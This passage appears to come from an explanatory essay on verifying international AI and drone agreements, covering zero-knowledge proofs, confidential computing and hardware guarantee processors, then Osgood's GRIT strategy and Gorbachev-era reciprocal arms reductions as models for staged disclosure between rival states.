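Zero-knowledge proofs could let rivals show that a statement is true without revealing why. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that in early 2025 they still required enormous amounts of extra computing and did not hide a model's architecture. It describes confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area of a chip, as more promising. Ansari found that the versions then available for AI chips could not cover work spread across many chips, such as the largest training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, which secretive states want to avoid.

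Rivals must also trust the checking hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that sits beside an AI chip and reports on or restricts what it does. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply one, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Testers would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been sabotaged, examining one in every thousand devices would give testers a 63% chance of finding at least one of them.

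Aarne and Petrie consider putting these processors in drones to prove that a human is in the loop, an idea they describe as quite speculative. A processor that only reports could stop reporting at any moment, though its silence would be a warning. One that enforces human approval would be more reassuring, provided that the army could not replace it with an ordinary chip when war began. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also raises the problem of swapped chips. For now, a state can use computing checks to learn something about its rival's data centres, but not whether 400 drones wait for approval.

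### Osgood's small steps and Gorbachev's large ones

Two distrustful states may be unable to agree on any inspection. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one of them begin alone, a strategy he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. The state announces a small concession, explains that it is part of a series, and invites the rival to reply in whatever way it likes. It then carries out the concession on schedule and in a form the rival can check, even if the rival has promised nothing. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state responds in proportion and later tries again. It keeps enough strength throughout to defend itself.

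Small steps limit what a state loses if its rival exploits them, but in Kydd's model, a step that is too small proves nothing. Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests fits this fairly well. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

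In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks there. Even so, the new Bush administration spent its first months reviewing whether to trust him. Its doubts faded mainly after he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, which was a much greater sacrifice.

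The best example of reciprocation came in September 1991, when President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two leaders did not wait for a treaty, but they arranged no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises. Relations were already good by then and the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the exchange does not show that GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction) would work between confident rivals.

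Two neighbouring states with armed drones could disclose information in stages. One could publish its review procedure and begin announcing flights, then invite its neighbour to an observed test. If the neighbour did the same, the first state could open its weapon-release code to inspection and move a quarter of its drones to bases too far away to reach the border. A state preparing an attack could easily take the first few steps, but moving the drones would leave it with fewer to use in the attack.
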